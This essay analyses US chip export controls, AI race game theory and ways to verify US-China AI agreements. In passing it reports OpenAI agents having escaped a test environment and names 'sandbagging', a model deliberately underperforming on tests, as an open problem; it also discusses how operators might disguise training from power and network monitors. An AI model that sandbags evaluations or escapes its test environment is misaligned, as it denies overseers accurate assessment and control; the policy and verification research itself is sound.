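Huang claims that the controls helped Chinese competitors, and they did increase demand for those companies' chips. In December 2025, the research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would take about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips this year. More customers also lead to better software, and Huawei has made its newest chip easier to program for people used to Nvidia's.

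Huawei's output of Ascend chips nearly doubled in 2026, but much of the production in 2025 and 2026 used foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company. Those supplies will run out, and Huawei can't meet extra demand if it has no memory for its chips.

The chip controls increased demand for Huawei's products, while the controls on equipment and memory limited how many it could make. For the next two or three years the limit on supply looks much more important, which also weakens the argument that each H200 sold to China would replace an Ascend. The longer-term effect could be different, because Huawei is developing a way to stack layers of circuits that would fit more transistors into a chip without the newest lithography machines, and the export controls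 don't cover most of the tools for bonding two layers. But the first Ascend chip to use the method is due in 2030. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch expects Huawei's output that year to be only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia will make in 2028.

Beijing wanted independence in chips anyway, but before the controls Nvidia still had about 90 percent of the Chinese market. The controls probably brought forward the switch to domestic chips by several years. But China does not yet have more computing power than it would have had if it had kept buying American chips.

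### Data that would settle it

The best test will come after 17 February 2027, the deadline for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies to have a licence or stop. If rented chips were essential to China's best models, the gap between American and Chinese models should start to widen in the second half of 2027, once developers finish the models they are training now. If the gap stays at three months even though the rentals have actually ended, either computing power matters less than supporters of the controls believe, or smuggling and distillation are making up for the lost rentals.

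Several other figures would help to tell those explanations apart:

- **Rentals.** BIS will learn from the licence applications how many chips Chinese companies use abroad. It could publish the total without naming customers.
- **Smuggling.** Nvidia could give investigators the serial number and location of every chip that Megaspeed bought. A full reconciliation for one large importer would show whether Epoch's assumptions about missing chips are reasonable.
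- **Chinese production.** Huawei's output in 2027, after the foreign memory runs out, will show how much of its growth was Chinese. The number of working HBM stacks from Changxin Memory Technologies would be the most useful early sign.
- **Training compute.** Chinese developers could disclose how much compute their best models used, on which chips and in which country. DeepSeek did some of this for V3, but few companies do it now.
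- **Distillation.** Testers could compare models on new tasks in areas where American companies have never offered public access. A much larger gap there than on ordinary benchmarks would suggest that copying accounts for much of China's progress.

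## Does a lead make AI safer, or does racing make it more dangerous?

The chip controls have probably put China's best models some months further behind. Supporters of the controls hope American companies will use those months for safety work. A company with a long lead can delay a worrying model and still be first, while one with a close rival has a reason to skip safety tests.

But trying to widen a lead is itself a way of racing. China may respond by hurrying and taking more risks, and a disaster in a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans too.

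### A race between two countries

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to hold back or to race. The table gives the American payoff first.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Against racing to AGI* attributes to people who favour racing the view that the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. In this view, if China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both race and get 1, although both could have had 3 by holding back. In July, Trump said, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win", according to Asia Times.

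Now suppose that racing, by one country or both, carries a chance p of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 4 × (1 − p), which falls to 3 when p is 25 percent. When p is higher, each country prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. But if both are already racing, neither wants to stop alone, because it would get 0 instead of 1 − p. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma of this kind.

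The example also shows how much trust is necessary. Let q be the chance, in Washington's view, that China will hold back. Holding back is worth 3q to the United States and racing is worth (1 − p) × (1 + 3q), so holding back is better when

q > (1 − p) ÷ 3p

Washington has to be at least 78 percent sure of China if p is 30 percent, 50 percent sure if p is 40 percent, and 22 percent sure if p is 60 percent.

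The two governments may also disagree about p. If Washington thinks it is 40 percent and Beijing thinks it is 10 percent, Beijing expects a payoff of 3.6 from racing while Washington holds back, so it will race even if it trusts Washington completely. Washington expects this and races too. The less worried government therefore decides the outcome, so the more worried one has good reason to share its evidence of danger.

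All of this treats losing the race as being as bad as a catastrophe, since both have a value of 0. Suppose instead that a catastrophe has a value of −K, and that each racer independently adds a 20 percent chance of one, so two racers create a 36 percent chance. If China is already racing, the United States can expect −0.2K by holding back and 0.64 − 0.36K by racing. When K is greater than 4, holding back is better even if China won't stop.

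Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build a fuller model in which one country may be ahead and a catastrophe may be worse than losing. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers. When the countries are nearly level and don't fear catastrophe much, both race. If they fear it more, both would accept a pause if they trusted each other, and if they fear it enough, both pause even without trust. In another case, the leader pauses but the other country races because it sees a chance to overtake. A pause is easier to sustain when winning brings less of an advantage.

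*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model of a winner-takes-all race, a higher risk of catastrophe doesn't deter either side, and smaller disasters along the way don't stop the race because the prize remains. The model also assumes that both sides learn about safety at the same fixed rate, so neither can make itself safer by investing more. Much of the disagreement between the two papers is about whether governments would see defeat as nearly as bad as catastrophe.

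### How much safety does a lead buy?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard model of a lead. Each team is given a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

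If everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses

s = lead ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4 and full enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. If enmity is only 0.5, it chooses 0.8 and the chance falls to 20 percent.

This complicates the case for chip controls, because they could increase both the lead and the enmity. If they raised the lead from 0.4 to 0.6 but enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader's safety level would fall from 0.8 to 0.6. The units are arbitrary, so the model can't be used to tell whether the real controls have done this, but an argument that a lead makes AI safer needs to account for hostility too.

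Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result is that knowing more can raise the danger. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, their formulas give:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety when it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. When capabilities are public, even a strong leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close. But public capabilities can also make disaster less likely. With e and μ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent if all capabilities are public and 78 percent if each team knows only its own.

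Washington and Beijing may find restraint easier to sustain if each can see the other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't capture this effect because its teams choose once and can't react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes two firms that can change speed at any time, with a risk of disaster whenever the best model's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle. A firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, which makes speeding up less attractive. If capabilities stay hidden for a while, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, and restraint becomes harder to sustain. This setup seems closer to the position of two governments that will be watching each other for years. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

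They find that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and restraint is the only one when it is high. In between, either is stable, as in the two-country example. Faster safety research favours restraint, but racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

The economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a race in which the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the spread of the leader's ideas. This source of progress shrinks as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months to do safety research, and 27 percent if both pause. On these numbers, the leader's pause alone provides nearly all the benefit of a joint pause.

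The model's inputs are illustrative, and its results depend heavily on the main version's assumption that the danger ends everywhere once the first country's AI surpasses top human experts in every field. For a joint pause of 24 months, the estimated chance of catastrophe is 7 percent with that assumption and 79 percent without it. If the follower's AI stays dangerous after the leader's reaches that level, the leader's caution protects people much less.

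Gan also tests ways to lengthen a lead. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds 1.3 months to the 12-month lead. Halving the rate at which ideas spread adds 2.9 months. So better security at American laboratories might extend the lead more than another round of chip rules. A monthly limit on risk that binds only the leader raises the total chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader at the most dangerous stage, just as the follower catches up.

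Export controls that give the United States a lead also leave China behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a two-player race, and those who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. Governments may not behave like people in an experiment, but if Chinese developers respond the same way, the controls could make American AI safer and Chinese AI more dangerous.

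### Have the leading companies used a lead to slow down?

Even if the United States leads China, OpenAI has little room to slow down when Anthropic and Google are close behind it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top experts in every field. This takes 18 months if the companies race and 69 months if they follow a common rule. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less than under the common rule. Gan chose the inputs to produce the 18 months, so the comparison is illustrative, not a forecast.

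In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that splitting the same resources among more companies shifts effort from safety to speed. When the market is large enough, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental tasks, even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off. Chip controls on China do not address this race among US companies. The September White House accord does not address it either, since, as Gan notes, it sets no limit on speed.

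The best-known case of a company using its lead for safety is Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model. The model found thousands of unknown software flaws, the oldest 27 years old, and Anthropic gave it to selected defenders first. Dodge and Hochberg object that this "only delayed" the offensive capability and did not contain it. But a lead is supposed to provide delay, which defenders can use to fix flaws before attackers have a similar model. The better objection is that Anthropic delayed the model's release but not its own research, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

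OpenAI's September pause in training its best models is closer to a real slowdown, but it is only one case, known only from the company's own account, and it doesn't fully fit the theory. OpenAI paused during a close race, two months after its agents had escaped a test environment, so alarm may have influenced the decision more than any lead did.

Supporters of a lead also disagree about its purpose. Dodge and Hochberg want it for military advantage, but going as fast as possible leaves no time for safety. Amodei has described using a lead both for military advantage and for safety. In 2025 he hoped a temporary lead could become a lasting one, and in 2026 he called for companies to slow down.

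Companies could settle much of this by publishing when they start, pause and resume their largest training runs, and how much of their computing power goes to safety research. A lead is bringing the benefits its supporters promise if companies pause for longer when their nearest rival falls further behind, but not if they pause only after accidents or government orders.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

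The argument that the United States should race assumes that China is in the same race. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies as competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and physical products such as cars, phones and robots. They talk less about AGI, with exceptions such as DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu. Meanwhile, four American companies have announced $650 billion of AI spending for this year. VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) likewise found Chinese officials focused on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer.

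Brookings thinks China chose to focus on AI for factories and phones partly out of necessity, because its companies have less money and can't buy enough chips. That focus is less reassuring if the chip shortage is what sustains it, since Chinese companies might then chase AGI harder once they had more chips.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Beijing wants both frontier research and widespread use of AI, with each supporting the other. Its evidence includes a state-backed AGI institute founded in Beijing in 2020 and Xi's instruction to the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. That August, the government issued a national plan for using AI across the economy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

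This is good evidence that Beijing wants its own leading general models, but weaker evidence of a race to superintelligence. Some of the local programmes Jamestown cites are competitions for business applications, and the Chinese term it translates as AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. Wu has openly named superintelligence as the ultimate goal, but runs a company and does not speak for the state.

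Newer statements are harder to dismiss. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". The writer has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in AI far beyond it. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, but did not call for a slowdown. In terms of the two-country example, Chinese estimates of p may be rising while Chinese companies pursue the technology that creates the risk.

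The public record suggests that Beijing puts most of its effort into economic use of AI, while some leading Chinese companies aim for AGI. How China allocates its chips would be better evidence than speeches. A crash programme to build AGI would probably give one or two developers a large share of the country's best chips, but Epoch AI found China's computing power spread across many. A sudden concentration of chips, or a big shift from serving customers to automated research, would be a serious sign that Beijing's priorities had changed.

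### Do chip controls make talks harder?

The main evidence that chip controls hinder talks is that China protested about them in Geneva in 2024 and the talks then lapsed. Yet that November, with the controls still in place, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 Beijing agreed to an incident channel without any promise on chips, and it kept talking after Washington restricted chip rentals.

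The comparison is imperfect because Washington had also relaxed its export rules for the H200 chip before the 2026 talks began, as a contributor to the DigiChina forum points out. The trade truce also gave both sides other reasons to keep talking. Controls and modest talks can coexist, but nobody knows whether Beijing would have agreed to more without the controls.

An American lead may even have made China more willing to talk. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told DigiChina that Chinese officials first treated Mythos as hype or as a pretext for shutting China out. They then began to worry that American companies would have powerful hacking tools while Chinese networks remained exposed, which gave Beijing an incentive to discuss misuse and crisis communication. This supports Anthropic's claim that a lead brings China into negotiations, at least for modest agreements.

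The same fear is a reason to catch up. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race, and a scholar at Harvard Kennedy School finds that the controls created an acute "sense of urgency" in China to build its own technology. China could urgently want its own chips without rushing to superintelligence, but if it had them, it would have less reason to bargain for American ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety research.

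If Congress passes the chip bills and Chinese specialists still come to compare safety tests, export controls are not blocking technical work. Washington would have to offer a specific relaxation of the controls in return for a specific limit on frontier AI to find out whether they block more ambitious cooperation. If Beijing refused a generous offer, that would mean chips were never the main obstacle.

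## Could each side check that the other complies?

Any limit on frontier AI would require Washington and Beijing each to hold back in the belief that the other was doing the same. Verification could supply some of the trust they lack, but how much depends on what the agreement limits. A limit on large training runs would be easier to check than one on drone software, because a large run needs a building full of chips, while a software change may leave nothing for an inspector to find.

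### Three promises to check

The United States and China could agree to cap training compute by banning any run above 10^24 operations, as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would. They could agree to require developers to test each frontier model before release. They could also promise to keep people in charge of major military actions, as Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed to do.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide the inspector's job into four tasks. The inspector has to confirm that:

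- the computing work a developer declares is what it really did;
- that work follows the rules;
- known data centres do no undeclared work on the side;
- nobody has a hidden data centre large enough to break the rules.

Verifying a training cap requires all four, because it means showing that nobody in the country has exceeded the cap. A cheater would look for the weakest point, so a single gap can make the checks ineffective even if they work well everywhere else.

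A duty to test models before release is easier to check because the developer has to prove only that it tested one model, which the public will soon see. Inspectors need not search the country for chips, but they still need to know that the company ran the test honestly and released the same model it tested.

Human control of weapons is hard to verify because there is no quantity to cap and often no site to inspect. The same drone can wait for an officer's approval or attack without it, depending on software that its operators can change after inspectors leave.

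The most systematic ratings come from Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a survey from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. They rated the prospects for verifying compliance with rules on AI-enabled weapons "very limited" at the time and only "limited" after the same effort.

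### How many chips it takes to break a cap

At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 does about 3.96 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second, so

days = training operations ÷ (number of chips × 3.96 × 10^14 × 86,400)

The draft treaty would leave at most 16 H100s unmonitored, and these would need five years to perform 10^24 operations. The 758 H200s that a Chinese company may rent abroad without a US licence would need about 39 days. Training at 8-bit precision would roughly halve both times.

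| Hidden cluster (H100 equivalents) | Power | Time to reach 10^24 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 80 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 29 days | 10 months |

The level of the cap therefore matters as much as the quality of the inspectors. To enforce a limit of 10^24 operations, inspectors would have to find clusters of a few hundred chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists two proposals that would forbid only training runs above 10^27 operations. Breaking that limit within a year would take a hidden cluster of nearly 100,000 H100s.

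### Searching for hidden data centres

Analysts identify data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt data centre, which can power about 10,000 H100s, usually has rows of cooling towers or large water chillers that look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1-megawatt data centre can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or supermarket. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like those on many ordinary buildings.

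Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can still find most sites of 10,000 H100 equivalents, but detection gets much harder below that. They rely on one test of an image classifier, which recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten assume that nobody is trying to hide sites, and they can't rule out concealed ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

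Electricity records help verify compliance if the host country's utilities share them. A data centre draws steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A data centre drawing 0.1 megawatts would be one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

Sales records cover more of the world's chips. Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. A million chips would be hard to hide in one place, because they would need about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. They would be harder to find if they were spread across a thousand buildings, with a thousand chips in each.

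#### Better algorithms and scattered chips

Today it would take about 16,000 H100s to complete a run of 10^26 operations in six months. A satellite should be able to find a data centre of that size. If better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability threefold a year, the number of chips after y years would be

chips = 16,000 ÷ 3^y

The cluster needed would drop below the 10,000-chip mark in about five months, then shrink to 5,300 chips after one year, 1,800 after two and about 200 after four. Governments could lower the cap to match, but that would not make small buildings easier to spot by satellite. New chips add to the problem because they do more work with the same electricity.

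A cheat could also divide the 16,000 chips among 20 sites of 800. Slow links between distant sites make training harder this way, but Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to do it with little loss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says it may be necessary to monitor even fairly small data centres for this reason. It recommends tracking the chips themselves, with searches for secret buildings as a supplement.

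### Following the chips

Most current plans for checking compliance build on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Shavit proposed that governments track specialised AI chips from the factory, that the chips keep limited records of what they do, and that developers save enough information about each training run for inspectors to repeat parts of it.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes an agreement under which each chip would have a unique identifier for tracking, and states would report where their chips were and what chipmaking machines they had. Inspectors could compare a factory's output with deliveries, then visit data centres to see whether the chips had arrived. This is practical because the industry has few suppliers.

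Chinese production is harder to cover, because foreign inspectors would need access to SMIC, a chipmaker that Washington has spent years trying to hold back. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address how the United States and China would check each other's tracking.

A registry would also start too late to cover chips that have already gone missing. Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of chips that governments might be unable to find, and smugglers have moved many more since. Old chips wear out and become outdated, but 758 H100s would still be enough to exceed a 10^24 cap.

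#### Asking for a chip back

One cheap way to check is to ask owners to produce particular chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. This would disrupt a data centre very little, because operators already remove chips that fail. In one fleet of 1,056 GPUs, they replaced about 0.45 percent each year.

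If a share f of the chips has gone missing, the chance that k requests will include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^k

Nvidia's first audit of Megaspeed could not locate 50,000 of 136,000 chips. If those chips were really missing, asking the company to bring ten randomly chosen chips to an embassy for inspection would have had a 99 percent chance of revealing the loss. If only 1 percent were missing, it would have taken about 300 requests to have a 95 percent chance. The US Bureau of Industry and Security would first need a reliable registry of chips, and embassy staff would have to recognise replicas and swapped labels. A US-China agreement would probably need a neutral laboratory to inspect the chips instead of an embassy.

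#### Asking a chip where it is

A chip can also help to prove its location. A trusted server sends it a random message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip is no more than about 200 kilometres away.

Researchers have made a basic version of this location check work on H100s, and Nvidia is developing one that will start with its Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The check can't track a chip in a warehouse, because the chip has to be running and connected. Someone who stole the secret key could answer from another place, and network tricks can distort the timings.

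The location checks in the Chip Security Act could also be inspections or company statements. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Democratic congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about it. Still, the working prototype suggests Foster is right about the basic technology.

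Location checks could soon help enforce export controls, but they are less suited to verifying a treaty. Nvidia's system relies on servers that Nvidia runs, and Chinese regulators already suspect American chips of containing hidden tracking features. Inspectors also couldn't use a location check to determine what a chip is computing.

### Monitoring known data centres

A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could exceed a training limit of 10^24 operations in a single night. Its owners could then copy the model to other computers without anyone noticing. An annual visit would therefore be of little use, and inspectors would need equipment that monitored the site between visits.

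#### Power meters

During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Power use rises and falls with this cycle. It has no such steady rhythm when a finished model is answering users' questions.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to track this rhythm from a meter on the building's electricity supply, even when the rhythm drifts. In simulations, five minutes of readings was enough to detect at least 96 percent of the training runs that made no attempt to hide. Of the eight disguises tested, only an extreme version of one, varying the amount of work in each cycle, defeated the five-minute readings. It hid training in up to 73 percent of them, but with a full day of readings the method still detected at least 87 percent of the runs.

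In small-scale tests, a developer using the disguise also needed 93 to 267 percent more compute to train a model equally well. If that held for large models, a 39-day run would take between 75 and 142 days.

The false-alarm rate in the one-day test was 0.1 percent, so an inspector checking 1,000 data centres every day could expect about one false alarm a day. Other computing jobs with a similar cycle would cause more false alarms. A meter is therefore better for deciding where to look than for accusing a government of cheating.

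Kimpson and colleagues have not yet tried their method on a real data centre, but tests on single chips are further along. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses measurements from an H200, and Kimpson and colleagues cite a test in which a fast probe on one GPU's power cables identified training with 97 percent accuracy. A building's meter takes far fewer readings per second than such a probe and mixes the signals of thousands of chips.

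#### Sealed network monitors

An inspector could also monitor the cables that connect a data centre with the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a sealed gateway that would work as follows:

1. All traffic in and out of the data centre passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway calculates a hash of each message, a short fingerprint that changes if the message does but doesn't reveal its contents.
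3. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the operator stores the messages.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator must send the matching messages to a secure facility, which checks that they fit the work the data centre declared.

If the operator has misreported one message in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much traffic there is. The gateway also removes small variations in timing and addressing that an operator could use as a code.

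The gateway should make it very hard to send a secretly trained model out of the building, though it would not stop the training itself. The building would still need guards or cameras to keep an employee from carrying the model out on a disk. The gateway exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

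A simpler device could limit how fast data moves between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but very slow links to everything else. These chips could still be used to answer users' questions, because text is a small amount of data, but they would be almost useless for a large training run. According to MIRI's survey, this is possible with small changes to existing equipment.

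#### Repeating part of the training

Shavit's scheme would let an inspector check what a known data centre had trained. From time to time, each chip would save a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. The developer would keep the training data, the settings and regular copies of the unfinished model. The inspector would choose a snapshot and repeat the training that led to it, starting from the last copy saved before it. If the result didn't match the snapshot, the developer would have to explain the difference.

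The smaller the violation, the more snapshots an inspector must check. Suppose an operator uses 100,000 H100s for a year and hides one unauthorised run among the legal work. A run of 10^24 operations would take up about 0.08 percent of the available chip time, so the inspector would have to check about 3,700 random snapshots for a 95 percent chance of finding it. A run of 10^26 operations would take up 8 percent, and 36 snapshots would be enough.

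This works only if the operator can't forge a convincing record, and Baker and colleagues list preventing such forgery as an unsolved problem. Chips also don't repeat their arithmetic exactly, so the inspector has to accept small differences, which a forger might exploit. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version that checks blocks of training separately, so several secure computers can share the work.

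Mathematical proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) favours them for this reason but identifies the computation they require as the main obstacle. In 2023, Shavit ruled them out for large training runs.

Small pilots have begun. Amodo, an engineering company, describes its work on a system that combines network monitoring with repeated computation on one rack of H200s in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted out racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team that tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including failures. Amodo has an interest in making the field sound promising. Nobody has shown that these methods work in a data centre of 100,000 chips.

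#### Security features inside the chip

AI chips already have some features that could help. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which could include software that keeps records for inspectors. Confidential computing encrypts data and lets only an approved program use it, so even the computer's owner can't read it.

Baker and colleagues think features built into the chips could eventually give the clearest view of what the chips do, but doubt that current versions would withstand a determined government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet cover jobs that used several of them, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Frontier training was therefore not yet covered, because it uses many thousands of GPUs.

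Trust may be a harder problem than engineering. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Each country would therefore have to trust the other's chip designs, whether Nvidia's or Huawei's. Meters and network monitors don't need the most advanced chips, so the two countries could build them together in an older factory and take samples apart to inspect them.

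Those external devices could also arrive sooner. Harack and colleagues think a concentrated effort might produce some within months, while new features inside chips would take years to reach a large share of the world's computing power. MIRI's 2024 survey estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in under two years. The pilots Amodo describes suggest that no one has yet made such a concentrated effort.

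### Inspectors and insiders

Visits are the closest to ready of all these methods. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments let them in, and could stay at the largest sites permanently. Scher and Thiergart argue that enough physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites the tamper-evident seals on nuclear materials as a precedent for inspecting hardware closely.

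In the Supermicro case, one of the accused allegedly set up dummy servers with copied labels and posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of the people they meet and make sure the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch on a randomly chosen chip and have it sign a message with its own key.

Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake, especially now that AI can generate convincing live video. An auditor can make faking harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking an employee to open a certain rack or hold up a code.

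The number of sites would also make inspection difficult. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. New START allowed 18 visits a year, and at that rate inspectors would need more than 18 years to visit each site once, even using the lowest figure. An AI treaty would need far more visits, or equipment to identify which sites to inspect.

Employees may know about violations that no instrument can detect. Inspectors could interview them separately and compare their answers, and a whistleblower programme could protect and reward those who came forward. Baker and colleagues consider both methods nearly ready to use, but can't say how well they would work.

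The more people know about a secret project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If each insider independently had a 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance of exposure would be 87 percent with 200 insiders but only 18 percent with 20. A government could lower both figures by choosing loyal staff or threatening their families. AI agents are also taking over more of the research, so a future project may need fewer people who could expose it.

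Intelligence agencies will look for violations whatever a treaty says. Their findings can guide inspectors, but a government may be reluctant to reveal how it got them, which makes it harder to convince anyone else.

### Protecting secrets

A company won't let a rival government look through its model weights, and a government won't reveal its most sensitive tests for hacking or nuclear knowledge. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries would build, inspect and guard together. The developer would first give the inspectors a hash of the model and training records, so that it couldn't substitute different ones later. It would then send the originals, encrypted, to the data centre, which would check them against the hash, run the inspectors' secret tests and release only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail".

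Limiting the answer to a few yes-or-no results protects the developer, because a spy can't use them to get out a model with billions of numbers. The operator of Cankaya and colleagues' gateway would have a similar safeguard, because a passive splitter in the optical cable would give the operator a copy of everything the inspectors received.

Smaller versions of this already exist. Britain's AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. But the participants wanted that pilot to succeed. Nobody has built a neutral site to hold American and Chinese models, and such a site would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies.

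Military data centres would be the hardest to open to inspectors. Harack and colleagues advise governments to build AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, so that an inspector counting chips would not also see a new missile. This advice is easy to follow for facilities that haven't been built yet.

### Checking tests before release

A testing requirement is already fairly easy to verify for open-weight models. Anyone can download a model and check that its hash matches that of the version that passed. American officials could also run their own tests on it without asking Beijing. These checks would work for many of China's best models, but few of America's.

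With a closed model, outsiders see only its answers. The company could recognise the inspectors' questions and send them to a safer model, or change the model after the test. To help detect this, inspectors could test the model in the neutral data centre, then pick some of the answers the company had given customers and check whether the same model produced them. This would need much of the equipment used to check a training cap, but inspectors would not have to search for hidden chips.

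Verification can show that a developer ran the agreed tests, but not that the tests measure the danger. One open problem Harack and colleagues list is "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. Even if an open-weight model passes, users can retrain it after its release with a modest number of chips, which may remove its safeguards.

Extending the duty to models that companies use only internally would make compliance much harder to check, because inspectors would have to know a model existed before they could ask for its results.

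### Checking that a human decides

Suppose the United States and China promised that a person would approve every attack by an autonomous drone. Operators could replace a drone's software the day after an inspector examined it. The drones move around, and their chips are too small and ordinary to count. To keep checking, the inspector would need constant access to the weapons each army most wants to hide from the other.

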